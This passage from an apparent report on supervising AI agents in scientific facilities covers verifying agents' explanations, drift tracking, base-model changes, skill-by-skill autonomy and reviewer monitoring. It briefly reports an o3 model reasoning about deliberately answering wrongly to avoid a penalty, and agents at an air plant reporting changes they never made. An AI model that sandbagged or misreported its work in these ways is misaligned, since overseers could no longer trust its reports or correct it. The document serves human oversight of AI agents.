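so the explanation has raised the reviewer's confidence only from 50% to 60%. Now suppose the agent must also predict a measurable effect beforehand, and that the prediction comes true for 80% of the sound deviations and 20% of the others, regardless of how convincing the explanation was. Among deviations that pass both tests, the sound share is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.06), or about 86%. The reason has become much better evidence because it could have failed.

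Gan's stage labels allow a direct test of whether a stated aim affects the action. When Gan fixed each of the three possible stages in turn, the model's preferred action changed in only 20.1% of decisions. The labels could still be correct, since some actions may suit more than one stage, but the label alone often can't explain the choice. The labels did have some influence. In the version trained on 200 demonstrations, the action advanced the task 83.3% of the time with the correct stage fixed and 65.4% with a wrong one.

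An agent that answers questions about a task well may also do the task itself badly. Across the ten models that Wu and Sun tested, scores for answering questions about diffraction correlated at only 0.56 with scores for carrying out complete analyses.

An agent's incriminating reasons deserve more weight than its reassuring ones. Reassuring explanations can accompany both sound and unsound actions, but a plan to deceive is much less likely to accompany a sound one. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 model reasoned that it should deliberately answer questions wrongly to avoid a penalty for doing too well. From its answers alone, the model would have seemed not to know the right ones.

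Claims about what the agent did are easier to check than claims about why. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) draws on experience with agents at the Advanced Photon Source, a large X-ray facility in Illinois. It recommends against using an agent's account to authorise an action or to certify that the action is complete. After a repair, for example, someone should measure whether the affected service works again, because a command can finish without fixing anything. Agents at the Korean air plant reported changes they had never made, which is a good reason to follow this rule.

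### Tracking deviations over time

An agent that passed every test in March may behave differently in June because its cases, its instructions or its underlying model have changed. The rate of deviations at each step is an easily measured warning sign. An overall rate is less useful because a fall at one step can offset a rise at another.

Suppose an agent has long departed from the expert's background method in 12% of cases, and last week it did so in 9 of 30. At the old rate, the chance of nine or more departures is about 0.7%, so the increase is worth investigating. But a developer who tracks 20 steps every week, and sets an equally sensitive alarm on each, has about a 13% chance of at least one false alarm in any week. Waiting for a second bad week is reasonable if the step is harmless, but not if it can damage a sample.

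A drop in the number of deviations can also be a bad sign. The agent may have stopped adapting to unusual samples, or the expert may have begun to copy the agent.

Changes in quality are similarly ambiguous. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) lists three causes that need different responses. If the expert's method has changed, the agent needs new examples. If the agent has become worse, its developers should restore an earlier version and review more of its work. If the criteria have changed, someone should apply the new criteria to the old results before comparing them with recent ones.

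### Changing the base model

Replacing the language model under an agent creates a new agent, even if its prompt and tools stay the same. Du and colleagues note that transferring an agent's saved records to another model does not guarantee equivalent behaviour. Some systems switch to a backup model when the usual one is unavailable. Du and colleagues recommend showing the user this switch or requiring approval for it. Otherwise an untested model might take over during an experiment without anyone noticing.

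Shin and colleagues designed AgentBuild to handle such changes. The scientist's rubric and samples stay outside the agent, so developers can move it to a new model and apply the same tests. Shin and colleagues call this "a re-tune, not a rebuild". It is a sensible way to preserve the expert's standards, but it is untested, since their single construction run did not include a change of model.

An unchanged average score is not enough to approve the new version. In Gan's study, models trained on 808 demonstrations with and without stage labels both completed 76.9% of unfamiliar tasks. But in 25 of the 402 evaluations only the model trained with labels succeeded, and in another 25 only the model trained without them did. If these had been an old and a new version of one agent, one case in eight would have had a different outcome with no change in the average. A developer should therefore compare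 the versions case by case and look closely at any case the old one handled and the new one doesn't.

The old version's clean record doesn't carry over either, because it is evidence only about the model that completed those runs.

### Raising autonomy skill by skill

Few agents are equally reliable at everything, so it makes sense to grant autonomy separately for each skill. A crystallographer might let an agent fit backgrounds without supervision but insist on approving any exclusion of data. In the Digital Apprentice, a framework from the company Pheo, each skill has its own level of autonomy.

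| Level | What the agent may do | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Watch human work and form hypotheses | Guides the agent's inferences |
| Sandbox | Draft outputs in isolation | Reviews every draft |
| Draft | Produce outputs meant for use | Approves each one before it takes effect |
| Autonomous | Carry out the skill | Intervenes in exceptional cases |

Moving from observation to the sandbox requires only a person's authorisation. After that, promotion depends on the correction rate:

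ρ = outputs that needed a correction / outputs in the period

A skill can move up a level only if its ρ is below a fixed threshold and lower than it was three periods earlier. If a validated automatic scorer exists, a set proportion of the skill's outputs must also pass it. A person must then authorise the promotion. The skill is demoted automatically if ρ rises too far or the cases become too unfamiliar, and it needs a new authorisation to regain the level.

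Making autonomy easier to lose than to gain is wise, but the rule has some odd effects. An agent that needed no corrections three periods ago cannot improve on zero, so strictly speaking it can never move up. Corrections may also reflect taste. If the crystallographer changes every straight-line background to a polynomial out of habit, the agent will look unreliable when it is only different. Reviewers should record whether each correction fixed a fault or reflected a preference, and only faults should count against promotion.

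Weber and Taneja tested their system for measuring and improving quality, but they did not test whether these promotion rules select reliable skills. In a pilot with 40 to 60 prompts per condition, the average score that a language model gave the outputs rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the system had learned the professional's methods. They call this an illustration and report no confidence intervals.

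Practice at the Advanced Photon Source follows a similar progression. In data analysis, Du and colleagues recommend that a scientist first ask for a plan, then approve particular actions, inspect the intermediate results and rerun only the steps that need changing. For a future facility-wide system, they propose first giving agents read-only access, then letting them make proposals for people to review, and only later letting them carry out selected procedures.

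On the facility's particle accelerator, most of the agents' work is still read-only. In one case, an agent searched two years of records to find which beam-position monitors failed most often. After an expert checked the procedure, the team packaged it as a skill that anyone could reuse. Agents may change the accelerator's settings only during well-defined measurements, using permitted channels and staying within set limits. Du and colleagues report that this progression has worked for them, but they don't compare it with other ways of introducing agents.

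### When few corrections mean little

Promoting an agent because of its low correction rate is risky, since the reviewers may have stopped checking. Someone who has approved 200 good fits in a row is likely to look less carefully at the next one. Weber and Taneja acknowledge this problem, known as automation complacency, and recommend monitoring the reviewers by periodically planting errors.

Planted errors also make it possible to correct the rate. Suppose reviewers correct 3% of an agent's outputs, and they catch 12 of 20 errors that a colleague has secretly inserted. They are catching about 60% of errors, so the true rate is probably nearer

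3% / 0.6 = 5%

With only 20 planted errors, the share they catch could plausibly be from 36% to 81%, so the true rate could be between about 3.7% and 8.3%. If the developer's threshold for promotion is 4%, the agent no longer clearly qualifies.

Testing reviewers with planted errors works only if those errors resemble the agent's own. Reviewers will spot an occupancy of 130% far more easily than a slightly misplaced peak, so a test of obvious errors would overstate how well they catch the agent's mistakes. Somebody must also keep a list of the planted errors and remove any that the reviewers miss before anyone uses the results.

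In independent re-work, a second expert does the case from the raw data without seeing the agent's answer, so a plausible but wrong structure can't influence them. This can find errors that nobody thought to plant. It takes as long as doing the work by hand, so a laboratory would apply it only to a small random sample.

An alternative that takes less effort is to have two people review the same outputs separately. If one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10 and they have 6 in common, the second reviewer caught half of the errors the first one found. The second reviewer's 10 are then probably about half of all the errors, so the total is about 20. Together they found 16, leaving about four that both missed. This is probably an underestimate, because some errors are hard for everyone to see.

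Random checks matter most after a skill becomes autonomous, because people then look only at exceptional cases. An error that looks ordinary goes uncorrected, so ρ stays low and the automatic demotion never happens. If the true error rate were 1%, redoing 50 randomly chosen outputs would find no errors about 61% of the time. Skills whose mistakes are hard to undo therefore need either a much larger sample or a person who continues to approve each output.
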